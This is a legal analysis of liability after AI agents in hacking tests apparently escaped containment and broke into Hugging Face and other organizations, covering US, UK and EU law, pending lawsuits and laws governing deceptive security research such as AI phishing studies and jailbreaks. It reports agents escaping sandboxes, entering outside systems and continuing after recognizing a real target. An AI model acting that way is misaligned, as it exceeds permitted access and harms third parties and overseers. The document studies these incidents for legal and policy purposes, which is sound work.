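President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", as Cohen and colleagues quote it. It specifically includes people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully when the data is then used for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

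A president can tell prosecutors which crimes to pursue first but cannot create a crime or remove the intent requirement from an existing one. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate what the order can do when they say that companies may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order applies only to access that is already illegal, and its verbs, "utilizes" and "employing", fit a criminal who directs an agent better than a company that loses control of one. In practice, the order affects prosecutors' discretion by giving them a reason to investigate borderline cases, and an investigation can be expensive even if no charge follows.

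By early December 2026, no prosecutor in the United States or Britain had announced criminal charges against OpenAI, Anthropic or their staff over these incidents, and the known lawsuits are civil. No court has decided how to assess intent under the CFAA when an AI agent carries out the intrusion. The absence of charges is consistent with Bailey's reading of the statute but does not confirm it, because complex computer crime cases often take more than a year to reach an indictment and prosecutors rarely explain why they have not brought charges.

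### Case 3 under the Computer Misuse Act

The CMA leads to much the same result. A company that starts a hacking test intends its agent to get into a computer that the company is entitled to attack. Because section 1 does not require intent towards a particular machine, a prosecutor might argue that the company intended access to whatever the agent could find. The prosecutor would need evidence that the company meant the test to extend beyond its own targets, and the use of a sandbox suggests that it did not.

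Section 3 looks more promising for prosecutors because recklessness about impairing a computer is enough. It also treats causing an act as doing it, so a company could not avoid liability merely because an agent issued the commands. But the company must also know that the act is unauthorized. Without proof of that knowledge, a developer would not be guilty under section 3 or 3ZA even if its agent shut down a hospital.

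British law makes it hard to attribute knowledge to a company. Under the traditional rule, associated with *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a company has a guilty mind only if a person who is its "directing mind and will" has one. In a large business, that usually means the directors and a few others. Parliament relaxed the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which makes a company guilty when a senior manager commits a listed economic crime while acting within their authority. The list includes fraud and bribery but not computer misuse. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained a clause extending the senior manager rule to every offence.

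That extension would matter for a company whose head of security learned that an agent was inside someone else's network and told the team to continue. The head of security would probably count as a senior manager, defined as someone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organization. An on-call responder would not. OpenAI's statement that its leaders did not understand the early signs would therefore carry more weight in an English court than in an American one, where a junior employee's knowledge can count against the company. English courts have also generally refused to establish a guilty mind by combining what several managers separately knew.

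On the facts OpenAI and Anthropic have published, neither company appears to have committed a CMA offence, even if one of the machines had been in Britain. The conclusion would be the same for the Medicare incident. The agent may have behaved like an intruder, but OpenAI had asked it to do research, and the company's staff recorded the break-in weeks later. OpenAI then took another month to tell the Australian government, which is hard to defend, but neither the CMA nor the CFAA punishes late notice.

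### The AI Agent Accountability Act

US Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) want to amend the CFAA so that such incidents can lead to criminal and civil liability. Hawley announced the plan on 29 September 2026 and promoted it the next day at a hearing he chaired. The senators had introduced the bill by 1 October, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

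News reports describe the liability standards in Hawley's bill differently, and the difference could affect who goes to prison. According to Roll Call, AI firms would be liable for designing agents recklessly, and users for deploying them recklessly. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking. The bill would also let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general prosecute both groups.

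"Should have known" is a negligence standard, and would be a large change to a criminal statute that has required intentional access since 1986. The reported standard for operators is much narrower. An operator who sincerely believed that a sandbox would hold would not know that the agent was going to cause damage, so that standard might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The standard for developers probably would have covered it if a court found the containment unreasonable. A laboratory testing its own model is both developer and operator, so the stricter developer standard would govern most of its work.

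The bill faces political resistance. Roll Call reports that Hawley's position put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, and that Republicans on his subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help much, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral. Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would hold them liable without proof of fault.

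Hacking tests put honest testers in a difficult position because the tests are meant to find out whether an agent can hack. A successful test would prove that the developer knew it could, and a court could still find that a developer should have known if it had avoided testing. Liability would then depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Developers remove a model's refusals and filters in these tests so that they measure its hacking ability rather than the filters. If a court accepted isolation, live monitoring and a working stop button as substitutes, the law would encourage laboratories to take precautions that Anthropic and OpenAI now say they need. If it insisted on safeguards inside the model, the most informative tests would carry the most legal risk.

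Outside researchers could also face liability. A university team that runs an agent to test how well it can hack is an operator, and if the team retrains an open model for the test, it may also count as a developer. It would have to meet the same standard as OpenAI with a fraction of the staff. An exemption for good-faith tests on consenting targets, limited to testers who follow stated containment rules, would protect this work without excusing a company that ignored repeated escapes from containment.

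## Civil claims and public enforcement after a break-in

Even if prosecutors bring no charges over a break-in, the owner of a computer that an agent entered can sue, and some public authorities can seek penalties without accusing anyone of a crime. A civil claimant usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A claimant can also demand internal documents and question staff under oath, which is useful when most of what the public knows about a test comes from the company that ran it.

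Civil claimants face a lower standard of proof, but they must still prove every element of their claim. A claim under a hacking statute depends on what the company knew or intended, so the parties suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in have looked for laws that don't depend on knowledge or intent.

### Suing under the CFAA

Under § 1030(g), anyone who suffers damage or loss because of a CFAA violation can sue the violator if the conduct involved one of five listed harms. These five harms also raise the criminal sentence for damage. A sixth, damage to ten or more computers, raises the sentence but does not support a civil suit. Most claimants rely on losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and those who rely on that harm alone can recover only economic damages. Claimants must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

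The statute defines loss as a victim's reasonable costs of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring systems, plus lost revenue and other costs caused by an interruption of service. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court said the definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files. The Ninth Circuit had already taken a similar view in *Andrews v. Sirius XM* (2019), when it rejected a car buyer's claim that a company had deprived him of the value of his personal information by using it.

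Suppose an agent escapes from a hacking test, enters a small firm's server and copies its customer list. The firm pays a specialist $150 an hour for 40 hours of forensic work to find out how the agent got in and what it changed. The $6,000 bill passes the threshold. At 33 hours the bill would be $4,950, and the firm could not sue on that ground. If the server also went offline and the firm lost $3,000 in orders, it could add that amount to the $6,000, for a total of $9,000. The firm might value the list at $200,000, but it still has the list, and after *Van Buren* that value probably does not count as a loss.

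Defendants can dispute even investigation costs. In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024), the social media company X sued a nonprofit that had used another organization's login to study data from the platform. Judge Charles Breyer held that X's spending on an internal investigation was not a technological harm because nobody had altered or deleted the data and the servers belonged to a different company. The small firm is in a better position because it owns the server and the specialist was checking it for damage, which the statute expressly mentions.

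Hugging Face, which had more than 17,000 logged events to investigate, could presumably prove a loss far above $5,000. Proving a violation would be much harder, because Hugging Face would have to show intentional access, just as a prosecutor would. Section 1030(g) also bars claims for negligent software design, so Hugging Face could not sue under it merely by alleging that OpenAI had built a poorly contained test environment.

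### California's hacking statute

The CDAFA, section 502 of California's Penal Code, creates crimes and a civil claim. Its basic access offence applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes such access. The owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue over any damage or loss, with no $5,000 minimum, and can recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. The firm with the $4,950 bill could therefore sue in California. It would have three years to sue instead of two, and a court could order the defendant to pay the firm's legal fees.

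The CDAFA also covers some conduct that *Van Buren* removed from the CFAA. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a person with a valid password can violate the California statute by taking or using data without permission. The researcher in case 2 might therefore persuade a federal judge that they bypassed no gate, yet still face a CDAFA claim for knowingly copying the stranger's order. Someone who saw the order by accident and kept no copy has a stronger defense.

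The phrase about causing access helps the claimant when an agent has escaped. A company that builds an agent, gives it a goal and runs it on its own servers has arguably caused whatever access follows, even if no employee typed a command. The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's CDAFA claim against Perplexity along with its CFAA claim, but a user had started each visit in that case. California courts also do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a state statute. The claimant's greater obstacle is showing that the company acted "knowingly".

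### Whether barring a defence proves knowledge

California Civil Code section 1714.46 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still raise other defences and present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

A claimant might try to use this section to prove knowledge, since some of OpenAI's agents recognized that they were attacking a real company. The claimant would argue that if OpenAI cannot separate itself from its agents' decisions, the same is true of their knowledge. Otherwise, a company could avoid the section by adding "and we did not know" to "the agent did it".

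That argument probably relies on too broad a reading of the section. The section's wording concerns what caused the harm, whereas knowledge is an element the claimant must prove under the CDAFA. A defendant who denies knowledge is arguing that the claimant has not proved that element, rather than using the AI's autonomy as an excuse. The section also lets defendants present evidence that they could not have foreseen the harm. It would be odd for legislators to allow that evidence while treating them as if they had actually known. The broader reading would turn any claim that requires knowledge into a strict liability claim whenever an AI system was involved.

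The section still helps a claimant who has other evidence of knowledge, because OpenAI could not argue that the agents' independent choice to attack Hugging Face broke the chain of causation between its test and the intrusion. If a manager had learned of the intrusion and let the test continue, OpenAI would have little left to dispute.

### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke the CDAFA by accessing Hugging Face's computers or causing them to be accessed, taking or using data, and introducing a "computer contaminant",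 the statute's term for malicious code.

LASST does not own or lease any of those computers, so it could not sue under the CDAFA directly. It sued instead under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices and lets claimants challenge practices that violate other statutes. LASST also alleges that OpenAI's conduct was unfair whether or not it violated the CDAFA, because the company left others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. The complaint refers to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to make cyber defence an immediate priority (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

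A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must itself have lost money or property. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. This theory has good support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the California Supreme Court held that diverted staff time can meet the requirement if an organization spends it pursuing an existing mission rather than preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI can still question whether three briefings about a break-in at Hugging Face were a response to a threat to LASST's mission or part of its ordinary work.

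LASST told the court that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law", according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The knowledge requirement makes the violation less straightforward. LASST's lawyers seem to have anticipated this problem, since they cite section 1714.46 and also allege that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Their best evidence is OpenAI's decision to resume testing in early July, which shows at most that staff knew the agents could escape.

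LASST's suit seeks an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization, including through agents. It does not seek damages, which private claimants cannot get under the Unfair Competition Law. If OpenAI is right that nobody there knew about the July attack while it was under way, an identical attack would not breach that order. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that an injunction would give OpenAI and the industry an incentive to change how they develop models. An order requiring specific containment measures would do so more directly.

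OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". Whitmer told *Wired* that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting, and attributed this to "structural reasons". Hugging Face has until about July 2028 to bring a CFAA claim and July 2029 to bring a CDAFA claim.

### The Attorney General's suit

State authorities had begun investigating before LASST filed its complaint. A group of states accused OpenAI of failing to test its technology responsibly (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court on 28 September to stop it from developing models without independent oversight. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General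 Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta later complained that OpenAI had answered mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by giving assurances that it strictly controlled such tests.

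Both theories avoid the main weakness in LASST's case. To show that an assurance was misleading, the state has to prove that it was likely to deceive people, not that OpenAI intended this or knew where its agents were. OpenAI might reply that the First Amendment protects its statements about safety as contributions to a public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument, holding that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech. OpenAI's statements about how it tests its products seem at least as commercial. The state would still have to identify particular assurances and show that they were misleading when OpenAI made them.

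A public nuisance is something that interferes with health, safety or the use of property for a considerable number of people. California has applied the idea well beyond traditional cases such as smoke and blocked roads. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a ruling that paint companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. Under that precedent, OpenAI's knowledge of the general danger matters more than its knowledge of one intrusion. Other courts have worried that this reasoning would extend nuisance law to any widespread harm, and Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment on that ground in 2021. OpenAI could also argue that a series of separate break-ins at particular organizations does not interfere with a right the public shares.

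The state's answer is likely to depend on how often OpenAI's agents escaped. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Those totals may include incidents that never reached an outsider. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists others that did, at the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory faces. Singling it out may be unfair as policy, but the objection is a weak legal defence because a regulator does not normally have to sue everyone at once. The objection also supports the state's claim that the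 danger was foreseeable.

Besides an injunction, restitution and the surrender of profits, Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Under the statute, that figure is a maximum, and judges must consider matters such as how serious and persistent the misconduct was. The statute does not define what counts as one violation, and the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts them. The table's figures assume exactly 80 acknowledged incidents and, for illustration, a million Californians who received a misleading assurance.

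| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack as a whole | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Each incident OpenAI had not disclosed | 53 | $132,500 | $265,000 |
| Each acknowledged loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each person who received a misleading assurance | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

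Counting incidents would produce a trivial penalty for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting agents would make the penalty depend on how the company divided its computing work, which has little to do with fault. California judges have more often counted victims or deceptive communications. In 2022 an appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI's financial risk therefore comes mainly from what it told the public. This is a peculiar result in a case about a break-in, and it could encourage laboratories to publish less about their safety measures.

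No ruling on the merits of either California suit had been reported by early December 2026. Both began in state court, so the meaning of section 1714.46 and the CDAFA may eventually be decided by judges whose interpretation federal courts would follow.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of those models. These duties fit what went wrong in the 2026 tests more closely than any hacking offence does. The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office had sent requests for information to developers of the most advanced models. She did not name them, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic.

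OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the EU AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The office also asked whether the break-ins had affected organizations based in the EU.

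Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious in public, saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A fine can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in sales, the maximum would be €300 million, regardless of the number of incidents.

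The dispute is over whether the Act covers these tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Some lawyers argue that this puts both companies' hacking tests outside the Commission's authority. The text strongly supports their argument, since OpenAI was running most of its agents on an internal research model that it had not released.

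The same provision denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were operating in the real world, but a company whose agents escape from a simulation by accident is not conducting this kind of test. The Commission would probably lose if it relied on this exception alone.

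People familiar with the Commission's thinking suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument has some merit, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, says they should do so particularly before a model first goes on the market. It would make little sense to require a test before release and then exempt every failure to run it safely. The companies can answer that the duty falls on the provider of a model on the market, and that a recital cannot override an article.

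The Commission would have its strongest case if the model was already on sale when the test took place, because the exemption for work before release would not apply. The outcome could then differ between OpenAI's research model and Claude Opus 4.7, if Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.7 at the time. The duties on developers had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could fine them only from 2 August 2026, after the break-ins at Hugging Face and Anthropic's three organizations. A company could object to a fine for conduct that had ended by then, but not to one for inadequate risk assessment that continued afterwards.

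### Which route fits case 3

The outsider in case 3 may have spent a lot of money on the response, and it may have no contract with the company and no evidence that anyone there intended the access. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

Negligence, the general law of careless harm, would seem to fit best, but California generally does not let people recover purely financial losses from a careless stranger. Its Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 against local businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak. The outsider would argue that a reasonable company would have checked the connections, watched the logs and stopped the test. It would also have to argue that altered data or disrupted servers count as damage to its property. That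 would be difficult if the agent only read files, and the outsider could then have to pay for its own investigation.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026 to clarify AI developers' liability when their agents cause harm. The Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That would help the outsider in case 3 little unless the Act also covered response costs and did not require proof that the developer knew of the intrusion. A draft that did both would do more for victims than the Hawley-Murphy bill's criminal penalties, since a conviction does not necessarily pay for the clean-up.

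Under existing law, a suit by a state attorney general fits case 3 best, and unfair competition is a firmer basis for it than public nuisance. The state can challenge how the company ran its tests without proving that anyone knew where an agent had gone, and a court can order better containment. If documents show that staff learned of the intrusion and let it continue, a claim under the CDAFA is better, because the outsider could then recover its own costs.

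The claim that an attorney general could prove most easily depends on public assurances, so it would fail against a company that had promised nothing about containment. The Unfair Competition Law also concerns business practices, so it would not easily apply to a university team whose agent escaped from a campus laboratory. The owner of the computer the agent entered would probably have to rely on negligence, under which purely financial losses are hard to recover.

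## Laws protecting the people a test reaches

A tester who stays within the limits agreed with a computer's owner normally does not risk a hacking charge. But the owner cannot consent on behalf of everyone whose data, messages or trust the test uses. For example, an employer can let a team send fake emails to its own staff, but it cannot authorize the team to pose as a bank. Customers also keep their rights over their details when a shop lets a tester into its database.

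### Deception as a research method

In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) describe running into this problem while planning a study of online age checks. They wanted participants to wear simple disguises and show the systems various ID cards. They had designed the study to avoid unauthorized access, but it still raised problems under fraud law, partly because it used government ID.

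They define deception in security research broadly, as a false or misleading statement about identity, motives or methods that a researcher, or a system the researcher controls, makes to a person or a computer. The statement is meant to get information or access, or to see how the target responds. Their taxonomy has eight methods, several of which red teamers use routinely.

| Method | Typical deception | Example |
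|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing and red teaming | False credentials or network details | Emails from forged addresses, to see which providers caught them |
| Web scraping | Hiding who is collecting the data | Bots that recorded hackers' chat rooms |
| Scripted user studies | Participants misstate who they are or what they want | "Secret shoppers" who tested access to healthcare |
| Sock puppets | Fake accounts | 102 automated accounts that connected with over 8,000 Facebook users |
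| Social engineering | False messages to real people | Phishing experiments |
| Audits | Misleading inputs to an algorithm | Researchers who posed as advertisers to test job ads for bias |
| Attacks on AI models | False statements in prompts or training data | Jailbreaks |
| Research on ID documents | Altered or imitation IDs | Altered photocopies sent to companies with requests for personal data |

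### When deception becomes fraud

The broadest American statute covers wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. As Xiao and colleagues explain, a prosecutor must prove a material deception, an intent to defraud and an interstate communication. The scheme must also be one that would have cost the victim money or property if it had worked. Nearly any email meets the communication requirement, so a case against a researcher would usually depend on the intent and property requirements.

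Researchers can be liable for fraud even if they made no money. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's confidential business information was property, so tricking an employee into revealing company secrets could be fraud. In *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), however, an appeals court rejected a fraud claim against television reporters who had taken hidden cameras into an eye clinic, saying that a scheme to expose bad practices "is not a fraudulent scheme". That reasoning helps an auditor who catches a company discriminating more than it helps a team that fools office workers who have done nothing wrong.

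Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to pay the normal price for any paid service they test. They note that courts disagreed about whether a lie is fraud if the victim gets everything it bargained for. Two months after they published, the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that prosecutors need not prove the defendant meant to cause a financial loss. A tester who opens a paid account under a false name therefore can't rely on having paid as a defense to fraud, and would have to argue that the lie was not material, that they did not intend to defraud, or that they obtained no property.

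The law is less settled on whether lying to a computer can be fraud. Prosecutors used this theory against Aaron Swartz, who had downloaded articles in bulk from the academic library JSTOR while changing his computer's network addresses, but he died before trial. A jailbreak that falsely begins "I am a chemistry teacher" is also a lie to a computer. The developer loses no obvious property when the model writes an answer, though a secret system prompt might count as confidential business information.

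The First Amendment gives testers a little protection when they misrepresent themselves, though it does not protect fraud. In 2018, at an earlier stage of the *Sandvig* case, the court recognized an interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities to target websites". That year, the Ninth Circuit struck down an Idaho ban on lying to enter a farm but upheld a ban on lying to obtain the farm's records.

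Federal identity theft law covers using a real person's identifying details in connection with another crime. If a phishing test is not fraud or any other offence, mentioning a recipient's colleague does not make it identity theft. Fake ID documents are riskier, because making a convincing one can be an offence by itself. Xiao and colleagues suggest copying film prop makers, whose fakes look real only on camera, but they warn that courts disagree about whether a forgery has to be convincing to be illegal.

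California's Anti-Phishing Act of 2005 goes further than federal law. It prohibits getting people to provide identifying information online by posing as a business without its approval. The Act does not require an intent to defraud, and people harmed by a violation can recover at least $5,000 per violation.

In Britain, the Fraud Act 2006 covers a dishonest false statement, to a person or a machine, made with intent to gain money or other property, or to cause someone else to lose it or risk losing it. English law does not generally treat information as property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), the court held that a student who took an exam paper, intending to read and return it, had not stolen the information in it. A test that collects only information is therefore less exposed to a fraud charge in Britain than in the United States.

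### A phishing study with 101 participants

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could write phishing emails tailored to particular people. The researchers recruited 101 participants through flyers and university mailing lists and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work. An AI tool then searched the web for public information about its targets and produced accurate profiles in 88% of cases.

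The team randomly divided participants into four groups. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click a link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with human help. With only about 25 people in each group, the study can't show that the AI matched the experts exactly, but AI and expert emails both got far more clicks than the generic ones.

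The participants had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The team did not tell them that the emails would be phishing or that it would track their clicks, because a warning would have made them suspicious. It explained everything afterwards. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), adds that a university ethics board reviewed the study before it began, including how much personal information it used.

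The study appears to have been lawful mainly because the team took nothing of value. The link led to a survey, and the server recorded the click. The participants had also volunteered to receive emails, although their consent was incomplete. Xiao and colleagues warn that obtaining consent by deception is likely to cause more trouble.

If the link had instead led to a fake login page and the team had used the captured passwords to open participants' accounts, that would have been unauthorized access, because neither the participants nor the companies running the accounts had agreed to it. Collecting passwords without using them would be less clearly criminal, but it could break California's anti-phishing law if the page imitated a real business.

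A study can also be lawful without individual consent. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) targeted 7,741 employees of a German university, who could not withdraw. About 10% of those who received a personalized AI email clicked, compared with about 4% for generic emails. In a much smaller group, 24% clicked on emails a researcher wrote by hand.

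The emails were part of mandatory security training that the university's administration and elected personnel council had approved. Data protection officers at the university and the researchers' own institution approved the handling of personal data. The team processed the data on its own servers and analysed it without linking clicks to individuals. It argued that letting people withdraw would have required records of who had clicked, which an employer might use against them. Without the university's approval, the emails would have been a phishing campaign based on profiles of several thousand people, and very hard to justify under data protection law.

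Researchers can remove the deception. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, told 180 working adults that they would be judging fictional phishing emails, and showed them the emails inside a survey. The share who said they would click rose from 31.9% for the least personalized emails to 43.0% for the most, though people may behave differently in a real inbox. Participants also supplied a coworker's first name, which the team protected as a third party's personal data. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also relied on ratings, from readers other than the emails' targets, citing substantial ethical concerns about measuring the effect on the targets themselves.

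### What ethics review covers

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on people. It checks whether the risks are reasonable, whether participants can give proper consent, and how the team will protect their data. Federal rules let a board approve incomplete consent for low-risk research that could not practicably go ahead otherwise.

A board-approved protocol that limits what the team collects and requires it to debrief participants is good evidence that nobody intended to defraud them. But Xiao and colleagues report that many academics wrongly assume the board has also dealt with the legal risk. A board cannot give a bank's permission to use its name, stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or waive data protection law.

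Boards can also miss people affected by a test, because they consider only what the rules define as research on human subjects. The University of Minnesota's board decided that a project submitting deliberately flawed code to Linux, the open-source operating system, was not human research. The volunteers who had spent time reviewing the code objected, and in 2021 a senior Linux developer banned contributions from the university.

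Many testers have no such board. Company laboratories that take no federal research money often don't need one, and neither institution in the German study had one.

### Personal data seen by accident

UK data protection law applies to information about identifiable people even if it is public. A researcher who decides why and how to use such data must have a lawful basis for using it, collect no more than the work needs, keep it secure and delete it when it is no longer needed. They must normally tell the people concerned, with exceptions such as when this would seriously impair research. For serious breaches, the regulator can fine an organization up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

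Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the controller, the organization responsible for the data. Keeping the data without that consent can also be an offence, even if the person obtained it innocently. A tester who sees a stranger's record by accident is therefore safest if they stop, report it and keep no copy.

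The Act has defences that the CMA lacks. A person is not guilty under section 170 if they reasonably believed that the controller would have consented had it known the circumstances. Another defence protects people who act with a view to publishing academic or journalistic work and reasonably believe that the public interest justifies their actions. A researcher could therefore have a defence for taking the data but no defence under the CMA for the unauthorized access that revealed it.

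Section 171 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in data from which a controller has removed identifying details, without that controller's consent. If a hospital releases records without names and a red team gets a model to work out who the patients are, the team may have committed the offence, even if anyone can download the records.

Section 172 gives researchers a narrow but usable defence. The tester must have been testing how well the data was de-identified, without intending to cause or threaten damage or distress, and must have reasonably believed that the public interest justified the re-identification. They must also notify the controller or the regulator without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible. A team that held back its findings for a conference six months later would lose this defence. Testing whether a model can unmask the author of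 an anonymous post probably falls outside section 171, because no controller had de-identified the post. Ordinary data protection law still applies.

### Intercepted communications

Under the US Wiretap Act, using a device to intentionally intercept the contents of a communication is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. One party's consent is normally enough, so a shop can let a tester read customers' live conversations with its AI assistant. Some states, such as California, require the consent of all parties, so the customers may have to agree too.

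Federal courts have generally held that interception covers only messages in transit. A separate statute, the Stored Communications Act, covers unauthorized access to messages held by a communications service, but users can authorize access to their own messages. Under federal law, a volunteer can therefore usually let researchers test an AI email assistant on the volunteer's inbox.

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is stricter in two ways. It treats a message as still in transmission while the system stores it, even after delivery, and it generally requires consent from both the sender and the recipient. Using a tool to monitor a volunteer's webmail may therefore require consent from everyone who writes to the volunteer. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

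Intercepting messages on a private system, such as an office network, is not a crime if whoever controls the system permits it, but senders and recipients may still be able to sue. Regulations let businesses monitor their systems for purposes such as security if they make reasonable efforts to tell users. A team can avoid most of these problems by creating its own accounts and filling them with messages it wrote.

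### Outputs that are illegal to create or keep

Most harmful chatbot output is legal to possess. Sexual images of children are the main exception, and a research purpose gives little protection. The law treats the image itself as a harm, and exempting anyone who claims a research purpose would give offenders an easy excuse.

Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that, in England and Wales, the offences of creating, possessing and distributing such images extend to realistic AI-generated ones. Having a "legitimate reason" is a defence to possessing an image. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the High Court accepted that genuine research could qualify but told courts to be sceptical. The defence does not apply to making an image, which is what a tester does by getting a model to generate one.

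American law is narrower. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that the First Amendment protects wholly synthetic sexual images of children unless they are obscene or show a real, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 by banning such images when they are obscene. This gives testers little protection, because they can't know in advance what a model will produce, and obscenity depends partly on community standards.

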